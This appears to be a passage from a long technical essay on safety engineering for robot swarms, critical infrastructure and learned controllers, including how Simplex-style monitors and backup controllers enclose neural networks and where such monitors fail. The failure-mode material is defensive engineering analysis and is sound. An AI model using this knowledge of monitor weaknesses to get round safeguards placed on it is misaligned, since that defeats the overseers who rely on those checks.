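A partial failure leaves a component active but working wrongly, and in a robot swarm it can be much worse than a complete failure. A completely dead robot is harmless because its radio is silent, so the others no longer count it as a neighbour and steer round it as an obstacle. If a robot's motors fail while its radio still works, the others keep turning back to stay in contact with it, which holds the swarm in place.

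Winfield and Nembrini (2005) explain the individual entries in *Safety in Numbers*. For instance, a robot with a faulty control system would probably drive straight ahead and leave the swarm, but they counted the worst case, in which it stops or spins on the spot. They also assumed that few robots fail, conservatively under 5 per cent, which is a single robot in a swarm of 30.

Some faults are much more common than others, so the totals don't mean that half of the faults that occur will be harmless. Winfield and Nembrini expected the motors to be a robot's least reliable part, and motor failure is one of the two faults with serious effects. They also judged severity by whether the swarm could still do its job. A robot that loses radio contact and wanders off at random is a minor problem for the swarm, but it could be a serious one for a person in its way. Before using such a swarm near people,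 engineers would have to repeat the analysis, judging severity by injuries to people.

Winfield and colleagues still concluded that swarms tolerate failures unusually well, without any special effort by the designer. They made an exception for partial failures, which they thought designers of life-critical swarms would have to counter deliberately.

### The best size for a swarm

Winfield and colleagues also replaced the simple formula with one that allows for anchoring. Each robot either works, has failed motors with probability *p*₁, or is completely dead with probability *p*₆. The swarm succeeds if no robot is anchoring it and at least one robot is alive:

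*R* = (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ

The first term is the probability that no robot has failed motors. That includes the case in which all the robots are dead, so the second term subtracts it. Winfield and colleagues took *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, which gives:

| Robots | No robot anchors the swarm | All robots are dead | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9990 | 0.1000 | 0.8990 |
| 2 | 0.9980 | 0.0100 | 0.9880 |
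| 3 | 0.9970 | 0.0010 | 0.9960 |
| 4 | 0.9960 | 0.0001 | 0.9959 |
| 30 | 0.9704 | almost 0 | 0.9704 |
| 100 | 0.9048 | almost 0 | 0.9048 |

A swarm is most reliable with three or four robots. At that size, the chance that all of them fail completely is already tiny, so another robot adds almost no protection, but it could anchor the swarm if its motors fail. For a swarm of 100 to be as reliable as a swarm of three, the probability of motor failure would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 25,000.

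Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to this result. Under the formula, one live robot is enough, although a single robot can't surround anything, and every anchor is fatal, although simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull itself free. The figure of three or four is therefore not a design rule. More generally, redundancy protects against parts that stop working, but it also adds parts that could start doing harm.

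### Ten robots and a beacon

Some years later, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield challenged the common assumption that swarms are robust by default. They used ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks and deliberately made some of them fail.

The swarm had to travel to an infrared beacon. Each robot avoided neighbours that came too close. If it had not needed to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it turned towards the middle of the swarm, which it estimated from the flashing infrared lights on the other robots. Its beacon sensor registered only whether the beacon's light reached it, not the light's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moved the whole swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. In practice, the method needed at least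 five robots to work.

Bjerknes and Winfield therefore used a formula for systems that need at least *k* working parts out of *N*. If a robot runs for an average of *M* hours before it fails, the chance that it still works after *t* hours is *r* = exp(−*t*/*M*), and the chance that at least *k* robots still work is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. They had no failure records for e-pucks, so they took *M* = 8 hours from an earlier study of 13 robots by other manufacturers. With *k* = 5 and *N* = 10, the swarm has a 99.5 per cent chance of still having enough robots after 100 minutes, by which time it has travelled about 12 metres. After 400 minutes the chance is only 46 per cent.

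This calculation still treats failed robots as harmless. To find out how much harm they do, Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each type of failure:

| Failure | Mean time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
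| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

One dead robot changed the time so little that the difference could be chance, since times varied by well over 100 seconds between runs. One robot with failed motors more than doubled the time. It kept flashing its light, so its neighbours kept including it when they estimated the middle of the swarm. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs. In the other six, the swarm escaped, but up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

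### Why larger swarms did worse in the model

Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that a larger swarm would take longer to escape from a stuck robot, even though it has more robots to spare. The diameter of a round swarm of *N* robots is proportional to √*N*, and their earlier analysis had found that its speed is proportional to 1/√*N*. To escape, the swarm has to travel half its diameter on average. Dividing this distance by the speed gives a recovery time proportional to *N*. Since ten robots took 879 seconds, *N* robots should take about 87.9*N* seconds.

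Other robots can fail during that time. If each robot runs for *M* seconds on average before failing, the expected number of new failures is roughly

*N* × 87.9*N* / *M* = 87.9*N*²/*M*

Bjerknes and Winfield estimated from the experiments that a swarm can cope if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. The number of failures it can tolerate therefore grows in proportion to its size, but the number that occur while it recovers from one stuck robot grows with the square of its size. If each robot runs for an average of eight hours between failures, the two numbers are equal at about 33 robots. A swarm of 40 would need almost an hour to recover from one stuck robot and would suffer between four and five more failures in that time, but it can tolerate only four. The full model gives a swarm of 40 a reliability of 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for 20 robots. If the robots ran for 24 hours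 between failures, a swarm of 70 would reach 0.9.

The prediction for 40 robots is poorly supported because, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledged, they have no evidence from swarms of more than ten. The recovery time is an average over ten very variable runs, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter. The limit of a tenth is even more doubtful. They observed only that ten robots could cope with one stuck robot and often couldn't cope with two. The prediction would be too optimistic if a larger swarm can also cope with only one, and too pessimistic if each stuck robot in a large swarm affects only the robots near it. The model also treats every failure as the worst kind.

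The reliability of 0.5 is therefore a rough guess. But one counterexample is enough to show that swarms aren't robust by default, and Bjerknes and Winfield's runs with two stuck robots provide one without any extrapolation. Their result applies to tasks that need several robots to interact. It is much weaker evidence about a task such as searching a field, where any robot can do the job alone and more robots just finish it sooner.

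### Finding the faulty robots

Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that no large self-organising system can work without an active way of dealing with faulty members. Animals have immune systems for this, so their robustness isn't automatic either. Robots in a swarm need to recognise a faulty neighbour and stop responding to it.

A common method of detecting failed robots is for every robot to send a regular "I am working" signal. This detects dead robots, which do little harm, but it can miss a robot that has stopped moving and is still transmitting. The other robots could watch for this, but a moving robot with a camera has trouble telling its neighbours' movement from its own. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) borrowed a solution from locusts, which walk in short bursts. Each robot stops from time to time so that it can see which neighbours are really moving. It notes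 which ones are stationary and avoids them when it sets off again.

A healthy robot looks broken whenever it pauses. Shefi and colleagues therefore kept the pauses short and added some randomness to how robots treat a robot they suspect is faulty, so that a wrong diagnosis does less damage. They report that simulated swarms kept moving in a common direction despite severe faults. The simulations did not include errors caused by a real camera's limited resolution.

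Faults that come and go are harder to catch. A robot might lose its satellite positioning between tall buildings, pass wrong positions to its neighbours, and work normally again before anyone examines it. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) have each robot set up a backup communication route in advance. The robot compares what it receives by the two routes, and if they disagree by more than chance would explain, it switches to the backup until the fault has passed. The method kept formations of 20 robots in shape. But it relies on a hierarchy under a leader robot, and Oğuz and colleagues assumed that the leader had no faults. Robots can replace a leader, but the swarm gives up some self-organisation to make faults easier to find.

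The simplest response to a robot known to be faulty is to switch it off, which turns a partial failure into a complete one. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, found that switched-off robots can also obstruct working ones. He simulated up to 20 robots carrying items back to a base while their motors and sensors gradually deteriorated. In one version, the other robots' behaviour helped to reveal which robots were deteriorating, and these were switched off where they stood and replaced. Working robots spent longer near the switched-off ones while finding a way round, so they were more likely to fail there too, and the obstacle grew. Where the route ran through corridors two metres wide, switched-off robots could block it completely.

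O'Keeffe's alternative was to send deteriorating robots back to base for repair while they could still move. With the same fault detector, this usually brought in between 64 and 209 per cent more items than switching them off. That comparison favours repair, because the detector reported faults at a stage that suited repair but was too early for switching robots off. When he compared repair with switching robots off at the best possible moment, the two methods usually performed about equally well. Repair still leaves fewer dead robots in the way, but it requires a base that the robots can reach, which a swarm in a collapsed building or among asteroids may not have.

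### Saying what a swarm must do

Recognising a faulty robot requires a definition of what counts as working, which is harder to set for the swarm as a whole. Winfield and colleagues noted that a robot often can't tell when the swarm has finished its task. Robots that push scattered objects into a pile may then take the pile apart and build another elsewhere. "Surrounded" also needs a numerical definition, such as how densely and evenly the robots have to stand around an object.

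One approach is to write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In the object-surrounding swarm, for example, radio links may break briefly, but the network must not stay broken for longer than a fixed time *C*. In temporal logic this becomes

always (if the network is broken, then it is whole again within *C*)

An engineer can check whether any recorded run satisfies this formula, and may also be able to prove that every run does. Winfield and colleagues reported using the method on this swarm, describing single robots first and then building up to the whole swarm. They presented it as a way to specify swarm behaviour and possibly prove it, and said that engineers were a long way from having a complete set of tools. The number of combinations a proof must cover still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

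A more recent proposal covers the whole development process. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted the six stages of AMLAS, the York method for learned software, to swarms. They observed that existing safety standards for robots deal with individual machines and leave out hazards that arise only from the group. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events with between 50 and 10,000 visitors. Among its requirements are these:

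- In a day without faults, the swarm has less than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second. In a day with faults, it has fewer than two.
- A robot within three metres of a visitor travels at less than 0.25 metres per second.
- Less than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and each robot there moves at least once every 100 seconds.

Numbers like these make "the swarm should be safe" testable and set a limit in advance on how much worse the swarm may perform when robots break. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest different methods for different requirements. A mathematical model of how robots change from one state to another can estimate how long they stand still, while the effects of a broken wheel are easier to study in simulations or with real robots.

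Some of the numerical requirements would be hard to test. One is that high-speed collisions rise by less than 0.1 per cent when half the robots have motor faults. Detecting such a small rise would take roughly eight million collisions with faults and as many without. At one collision a day, recording eight million would take more than 20,000 years. The limit of two collisions a day is far more practical.

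The requirements may also not cover the worst danger, which is that the robots block an exit during a fire. A collision would rarely do much harm, because the robots weigh less than three kilograms, carry less than two and move slowly. Abeywickrama and colleagues list the blocking of critical paths as a hazard, but none of their example requirements mentions exits. A group of robots could block a doorway and still satisfy the rule about standing still, as long as each one moved every 100 seconds. A requirement to keep exits clear would be easy to add, which is a good reason to write the requirements down and let other people look for what is missing.

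A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square, but they had not yet worked through the whole process for a real swarm. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, consider large swarms for real-world use "a mess", a management-theory term for a set of problems that people can't solve one at a time. For instance, rules that let a swarm learn also make it harder to verify, which affects whether regulators and the public will accept it.

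### Sandpiles and infrastructure

Power grids and communication networks also consist of many parts that react to their neighbours. Stepney argued in *Critical Critical Systems* that protecting such a network against small failures may lead to larger ones. Her argument uses the theory of self-organised criticality, whose standard example is a simulated sandpile.

In the usual version, grains fall one at a time onto a grid. When a square has four grains it topples, sending one grain to each of the four squares beside it. Some of those squares may then topple too, and grains that fall over the edge disappear. At first the pile is flat and little happens. As it gets steeper, avalanches become larger and carry more sand away. The pile eventually stays close to a critical slope, where the sand that arrives balances the sand that leaves. Nobody has to set this slope, so it is called self-organised.

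At the critical slope, one more grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole pile. The sizes follow a power law:

number of avalanches of size *s* ∝ *s*^(−*α*)

Under a power law, making *s* ten times larger always divides the number of avalanches by the same factor, whether *s* rises from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Avalanches have no typical size, and very large ones are far more common than under a bell curve. They also need no special cause, because the grain that starts a huge avalanche is the same as any other. Real sand doesn't behave like this, as Stepney noted, although rice can.

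She applied the idea to forests. Small fires burn away undergrowth and leave gaps. If firefighters put out every small fire, the forest becomes denser, and a later fire may spread through all of it. Her second example was efficient traffic control. A control system can get more cars along a road than would fit if drivers were left to themselves, but if it breaks down, the road already has too many cars on it and jams at once. She concluded that engineers should keep important networks below the critical point, which means paying for spare capacity and accepting a steady level of small failures.

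This is an argument by analogy. Stepney was writing about the security of communication networks, and she gave no measurements showing that they are near a critical point. The analogy with forests also works only if something builds up while small failures are prevented, as undergrowth does. In a power grid, that could be the load on the lines. Demand grows, and after some years with few failures the owners see spare capacity as waste, so the grid runs closer to its limits until they invest after a large blackout.

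Blackout records give this idea some support. In 2004 Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that the sizes had the long tail of a power law. A sandpile model gave results of the same form. However, a power law is weak evidence for any particular cause. The storms that bring down power lines also vary enormously in size, and Carlson and Doyle showed that systems designed to withstand expected disturbances efficiently can produce power laws without being at a critical point.

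The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, fits part of Stepney's account. It began with ordinary events, including power lines in Ohio sagging into trees, and spread from line to line. But the investigators also found faults that people could have corrected. The trees were overgrown, and alarm software had stopped working without the operators noticing. Trimming trees prevents small failures, and it is hard to believe that the grid would have been safer without it.

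Her central claim, that suppressing small failures makes large ones worse, is the hardest to test because nobody can run the same grid twice with different policies. Researchers have found the effect in simulated grids, where some measures against small blackouts made large ones more frequent. Those simulations assume that demand keeps growing and that operators strengthen lines in response to failures. Because the simulations show that the effect is possible, engineers should check whether a protective measure is using up spare capacity, but the results don't justify leaving small faults alone in a grid that supplies hospitals.

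National infrastructure as a whole also has no central controller, since separate organisations run its power, fuel, water and transport. Carhart and colleagues describe how this affected recovery from Superstorm Sandy, which hit the United States in 2012. Power cuts made it harder to remove floodwater, and fuel shortages then held up emergency vehicles and work to restore power. Backup generators help during a fuel shortage only if they have enough fuel on site, so engineers who count backups also have to check what each one depends on.

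## Enclosing unpredictable software in simpler safeguards

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, argued that engineers can build safe systems around parts they cannot verify. The paper's example was a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button after major surgery. Nobody can verify what a person in severe pain will do with a potentially lethal drug, but the pump can still be safe if a simple limit inside it blocks dangerous doses.

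If a simple part can always overrule the unpredictable one, engineers only have to predict the simple part. Premise 4 of the argument against deployment may then be true of the learned software but not of the system. The York engineers who advised colleagues in 2000 to isolate AI behind conventional components relied on the same idea.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running.

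Sha explained the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. A short program then goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. The evolved program that returned an empty list couldn't have done so here, because it couldn't have deleted the items.

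Control commands are harder to check, because there is often no single correct command to compare them with. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state from which a simple backup controller could still keep it safe. In each control period, often a fraction of a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, reads the sensors and proposes a command.
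2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command, and the backup takes control.
5. Once the system is safely away from danger, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable ones. A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system in recoverable states forever. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

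The monitor has to act before the system leaves the recoverable set *R*. If the state can change at a rate of at most *m* and the monitor checks it every Δ*t* seconds, the state moves by no more than *m*Δ*t* between checks. A common rule is therefore to switch to the backup as soon as

distance to the edge of *R* < *m*Δ*t*

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The monitor detects the approaching hazard.
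- The system can reach a safe state in the time that remains.
- The backup works from whatever state the system is in when it takes over.

The monitor and the backup must also be running for the safeguard to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protected only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the shared operating system could disable the safeguard along with the controller. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both the monitor and the backup on a separate chip. It also reports that engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

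Sha's example of this architecture in service is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Engineers wrote both controllers by hand, so the example is evidence for the architecture but not for its use with a neural network.

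### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The backup is a short program that applies the brakes. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres

to stop. At any speed *v*, the recoverable states are those in which the distance to the obstacle is greater than 0.5*v* + *v*²/12. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves two metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at about 45 metres. An engineer can verify a program that does this calculation in an afternoon, and the proof holds however strangely the neural network drives towards the obstacle.

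The result depends heavily on how early the monitor detects the obstacle. If it detects the obstacle at 35 metres, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and is still moving at 10 metres per second when it hits.

The backup's assumptions matter as much. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 77 metres to stop. A monitor that used the dry-road figure would brake too late and hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warned in *RSimplex* that physical failures cause the same problem, because damage can change how a system responds and make the original backup unsuitable.

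However, the calculation needs the distance to the obstacle, and finding it may require learned software. A radar or laser scanner can measure the distance to whatever reflects its signal without a neural network, but a monitor that braked for every reflection would also stop for steam and plastic bags, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. Telling a plastic bag from a child is a task for learned software. If the monitor relies on such software, it has the same specification problem that prevents engineers from verifying a pedestrian detector.

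This doesn't make the monitor useless. The rate of crashes is

*λ*(crash) = *λ*(controller drives towards an obstacle) × P(monitor misses it in such a case)

If the controller makes this mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one case in 1,000, the car crashes once in a million hours. Testers could support the two figures separately with roughly 3,000 hours without the mistake and 3,000 cases without a miss, instead of running the whole car for three million hours without a crash.

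The 3,000 cases are hard to choose because they have to resemble the situations in which the controller makes mistakes, not obstacles in general. If the controller's network fails to recognise someone in a dark coat at night, the monitor's network may well fail too, and tests on randomly chosen obstacles would make the monitor look much better than it is. A monitor with a different kind of sensor is less likely to share the mistake, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to measure this rather than assume it.

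Other vehicles complicate this further, because one car's emergency stop may leave the driver behind too little room to brake. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes safety among many independently operating controllers as substantially harder than safety for one.

### Systems that cannot simply stop

The obvious safe state for a train is standing still. Ordinary train brakes come on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so even a broken pipe stops the train. Stopping can be dangerous in some situations, such as a fire in a tunnel, but railway engineers can use it as the backup for most faults.

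*Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian regulations require a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, and that similar rules are common elsewhere. A separate system can therefore shut the reactor down even if the control software has failed. But the fuel goes on producing heat after the shutdown, so the reactor stays safe only while the cooling works.

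An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state. It has to keep flying until it lands, so its backup must be able to fly it. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that predicts collisions with the ground. If one is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. This simple backup handles one hazard and leaves the aircraft in a state from which the pilot can continue.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, developed a more general system, Guardrails, that works out during flight whether a backup manoeuvre would still succeed. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a function *h* that is negative whenever the aircraft breaks a safety rule, and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It also needs a small set of states in which the backup is known to keep the aircraft safe, described by a second function *h*_b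 that is negative outside the set. From the current state *x*, the computer simulates the backup for the next *T* seconds and calculates

safety(*x*) = min { *h*_b(state after *T* seconds), lowest value of *h* during those *T* seconds }

If the result is zero or more, the backup would break no rule on the way and would end in the known safe set, so the current state is recoverable. With this calculation, engineers do not need to map every recoverable state in advance, which is rarely practical for an aircraft.

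Guardrails also avoids switching abruptly by blending the pilot's command with the backup's. A number *λ* sets the backup's influence, from 0, where the pilot's command passes through unchanged, to 1, where the backup has full control. *λ* rises as the aircraft gets closer to the edge of the safe region.

Singletary and colleagues tested this with the United States Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 scenarios over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and position, and Guardrails enforced the limits every time. Guardrails works the same way whether commands come from a person or a network, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved network. But five flights is a small sample, and a pilot may not think of the strange command sequences that a network could produce.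 The guarantee also depends on how well the model matches the aircraft.

Researchers disagree about how much engineers must prove about the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that wants a thoroughly verified backup, monitor and switching rule, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their design replaces advance proof of the backup with runtime checks, so the backup can also be a neural network, provided that the system always has a plan it has already checked. They proved the architecture safe, and in a case study neural networks kept simulated F-16s in a group from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

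Proving that the backup works then means proving that the checking program and its model of the aircraft are correct. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that when engineers work out the recoverable region in advance, the switching rule can only be as good as their description of that region. If they underestimate it, the backup takes over needlessly often, and if they overestimate it, the backup takes over too late.

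### Learned controllers in flight

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network that kept learning during flight, on a modified F-15 fighter with a pilot aboard. The project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that in the first phase the flight controls did not fully use the models identified for them. For the second phase, which flew from 2006 to 2008, engineers combined a conventional controller with an adaptive network. The controller calculated commands from a model of the aircraft, and the network added corrections as it learned how the real aircraft differed from the model.

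The network ran on a separate computer, and a limiter in the main flight-control system restricted its corrections. If the network had suddenly commanded an extreme movement of the control surfaces, the limiter would have blocked it.

Pilots flew the aircraft with and without the network's corrections while engineers simulated damage, such as a tail surface stuck in one position. In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported that with the tail surface stuck, the network generally improved the aircraft's response when the pilot raised or lowered the nose. But they also found that the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and reinforce each other.

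The limiter was a weak defence against this oscillation, which can build up even if each correction is small enough to pass. It limited each command from the network, but the danger came from the timing of many commands and the pilot's reactions to them. A Simplex monitor would have to predict the state of the whole aircraft, including the pilot, whose behaviour is hard to model. The project also encountered unpredictable control behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a follow-on project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, which sought adaptive controllers that engineers could verify and validate more thoroughly.

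More recently, learned controllers have flown the X-62 itself. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation first controlled the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the networks at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The programme had made 21 test flights by then. By the earlier calculation, 21 flights without a dangerous failure rule out only failure rates above about one flight in seven. The flights therefore show that such a controller can work, but provide very little evidence of how often a safety pilot would have to take over.

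### Bounds on what a network may learn

Another approach builds the limits into the network itself. Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin of the University of York developed the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), which combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, in which several rules can apply at once to different degrees. Engineers analyse the hazards before the system enters service and derive bounds on the function the network computes. The network can keep learning in use, but its output cannot go outside those bounds.

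The principle is easiest to see in a controller whose output is a weighted average of what its rules recommend:

*y* = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. If training may change each recommendation *y*ᵢ only between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, the output also stays between *a* and *b*. An inspector can prove this in one line without knowing what the controller will learn next year, so it is one of the few guarantees that cover adaptive software as well as frozen software.

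*Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, uses the example of a jet engine. The engine's main hazard is surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can cut the thrust or destroy the engine. In normal operation, the engine has to keep a surge margin of 6.6 per cent and a turbine blade temperature near 813 °C. But if the aircraft is about to collide with something, the crew needs maximum thrust, and it makes sense to accept a surge margin of 1 per cent and a blade temperature of 1,730 °C. Fixed bounds suited to normal flight would then prevent the engine from producing the thrust needed to avoid the collision.

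Bounds are also hard to derive when a controller has many inputs. If engineers divide each of ten inputs into five ranges, they have almost ten million combinations to consider. Kurd and colleagues called the task impractical for controllers with several inputs, and added that engineers can't analyse one adaptive controller on an engine separately from the others.

To remedy this, Kurd and colleagues proposed a framework that continually estimates the risk and changes the bounds during flight. The software that chooses the bounds then becomes life-critical itself. It depends on accurate sensors and a good model of the engine, and Kurd and colleagues acknowledged that imposing new bounds on a running controller could make its output jump suddenly. They had applied SCANN to their engine example, but the framework for changing its bounds was only a concept.

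### Restoring a broken condition

Researchers in Germany's organic computing programme expected disturbances to push a self-organising system out of its safe operating range occasionally, and wanted to guarantee how it would return. Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011), in *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*, called their method the Restore Invariant Approach. The invariant is a condition that separates good states from bad ones, and the good states form a "corridor". An observer monitors the system, and when the condition fails, a controller looks for a new arrangement of the parts that restores it.

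The main example is a group of machines that process goods in several steps. Part of the condition is that every machine can do the jobs assigned to it. If a machine's drill breaks, it forms a temporary coalition with the neighbours with which it exchanges goods, then adds their neighbours, until the coalition includes another machine that can drill. The coalition reassigns the jobs and disbands, while the rest of the factory keeps working.

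The controller may use an evolved or learned method to find the new arrangement, and such methods sometimes give wrong answers. A short result checker therefore tests every proposed arrangement against the condition and blocks any that fails. Engineers have to verify only the checker, whatever method the controller uses. Sha's sorting system divides the work in the same way.

In temporal logic, the requirement is roughly

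always (if the condition is broken, then eventually it holds again or no solution is possible)

This guarantee is weak for life-critical use. "Eventually" sets no time limit, unlike the limit *C* on radio breaks in Winfield's swarm, and the last clause doesn't require recovery once the system has run out of spare parts. If the condition is that an aircraft stays above the ground, restoring it after a crash doesn't help. Engineers would have to set the corridor well inside the safety limits and prove that the system returns to it in time.

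*Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-\* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures* (Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2013) dealt with part of this problem. Before the controller reorganises any parts, it puts them into a state in which they do nothing critical. In some applications they stop, and in others they continue their old jobs until the new arrangement is ready. This again requires a state in which waiting is safe.

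The evidence is mainly mathematical proofs, which the researchers constructed and checked with the help of a program called KIV. They also implemented the method for an adaptive production cell and for virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators that operate together. *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems* (2010), by the organic computing researchers Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues, predicted that no completely autonomous system would ever have sole control of a nuclear reactor, and that people would always make the final decisions.

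### Programmed self-shutdown

Sterritt and Hinchey borrowed a "stay alive" signal from living cells for swarms such as NASA's asteroid mission. It is a simpler safeguard because it isn't meant to repair anything. *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems* explained that the signal should confirm that a software agent or spacecraft is still behaving correctly and in the right context.

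When an ordinary "I am working" signal stops, somebody else has to notice and act, whereas an agent with programmed self-shutdown stops unless somebody intervenes. Sterritt and Hinchey also proposed a milder version, in which a suspect agent sleeps until its behaviour has been clarified. In one of their examples, a program arrives years late with an obsolete update for a network. It has valid credentials and works as designed, but it could bring the network down, so it should sleep until somebody confirms that the update is still wanted.

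Sterritt and Hinchey wanted this kind of built-in protection because analysis in advance was so limited. NASA's study of formal methods for swarms had concluded that a realistic analysis would need probabilities for the craft's actions, but they thought most of those probabilities would be little more than guesses.

Shutdown by default can disable a safe craft when signals get lost. Suppose a craft expects a signal every minute, one signal in 100 fails to arrive, and the losses are independent. If the craft destroys itself after three missed signals in a row, it has about a 40 per cent chance of doing so needlessly within a year. If it waits for five, the chance falls to about one in 19,000, but a dangerous craft then has two more minutes to do harm. In practice, losses are often not independent. A solar storm that interrupted everyone's radio for ten minutes would cause the whole swarm to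 destroy itself under either rule. This is a good reason to make craft sleep rather than self-destruct when signals stop.

Sterritt and Hinchey proposed the mechanism but did not claim to have tested it on spacecraft. Their proposal also does not specify who decides whether an agent is behaving correctly. Whoever sends the signal needs a way to detect bad behaviour, as a Simplex monitor does. The mechanism suits a mission that expects to lose 60 to 70 per cent of its craft on entering the asteroid belt. An insulin pump could use it only with an alarm, because the wearer can manage without the pump for a few hours at most. A pacemaker could not use it if the wearer depends on every beat.

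## Official approval, and software that changes after it

Engineers who enclose a neural network in safeguards must still convince an approving body that the safeguards are enough. Approving bodies ask for proof in two main ways. Some prescribe how engineers must develop the software and accept records showing that they followed those rules. Others let engineers choose their methods but require a safety case for the finished product.

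An assessor can check a prescribed process fairly quickly, because each step either happened or didn't. But the steps are designed for a particular kind of software. If a rule requires a review of every line of code, the maker of an insulin pump with learned software can pass even though nobody has examined the weights that determine the dose. With a safety case, the maker has to explain what keeps the pump from giving an overdose, whatever kind of software it runs. This explanation is harder to assess, because it may run to hundreds of pages and comes from people who want the pump approved.

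### Aircraft

DO-178C, the standard that regulators have accepted for airliner software since the early 2010s, prescribes a process. It sorts software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect), and sets 71 objectives for level A. Much of the work goes into traceability. Engineers break each system requirement down into software requirements, and these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They record the links in both directions and connect every requirement to its tests. If they can't trace a piece of code to a requirement, they have to remove it or justify it, even if it seems harmless.

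For a neural network, this chain breaks at the low-level requirements. "Keep the aircraft on the centre line of the taxiway" is an acceptable requirement for the whole network, but nobody can write a requirement for a single weight.

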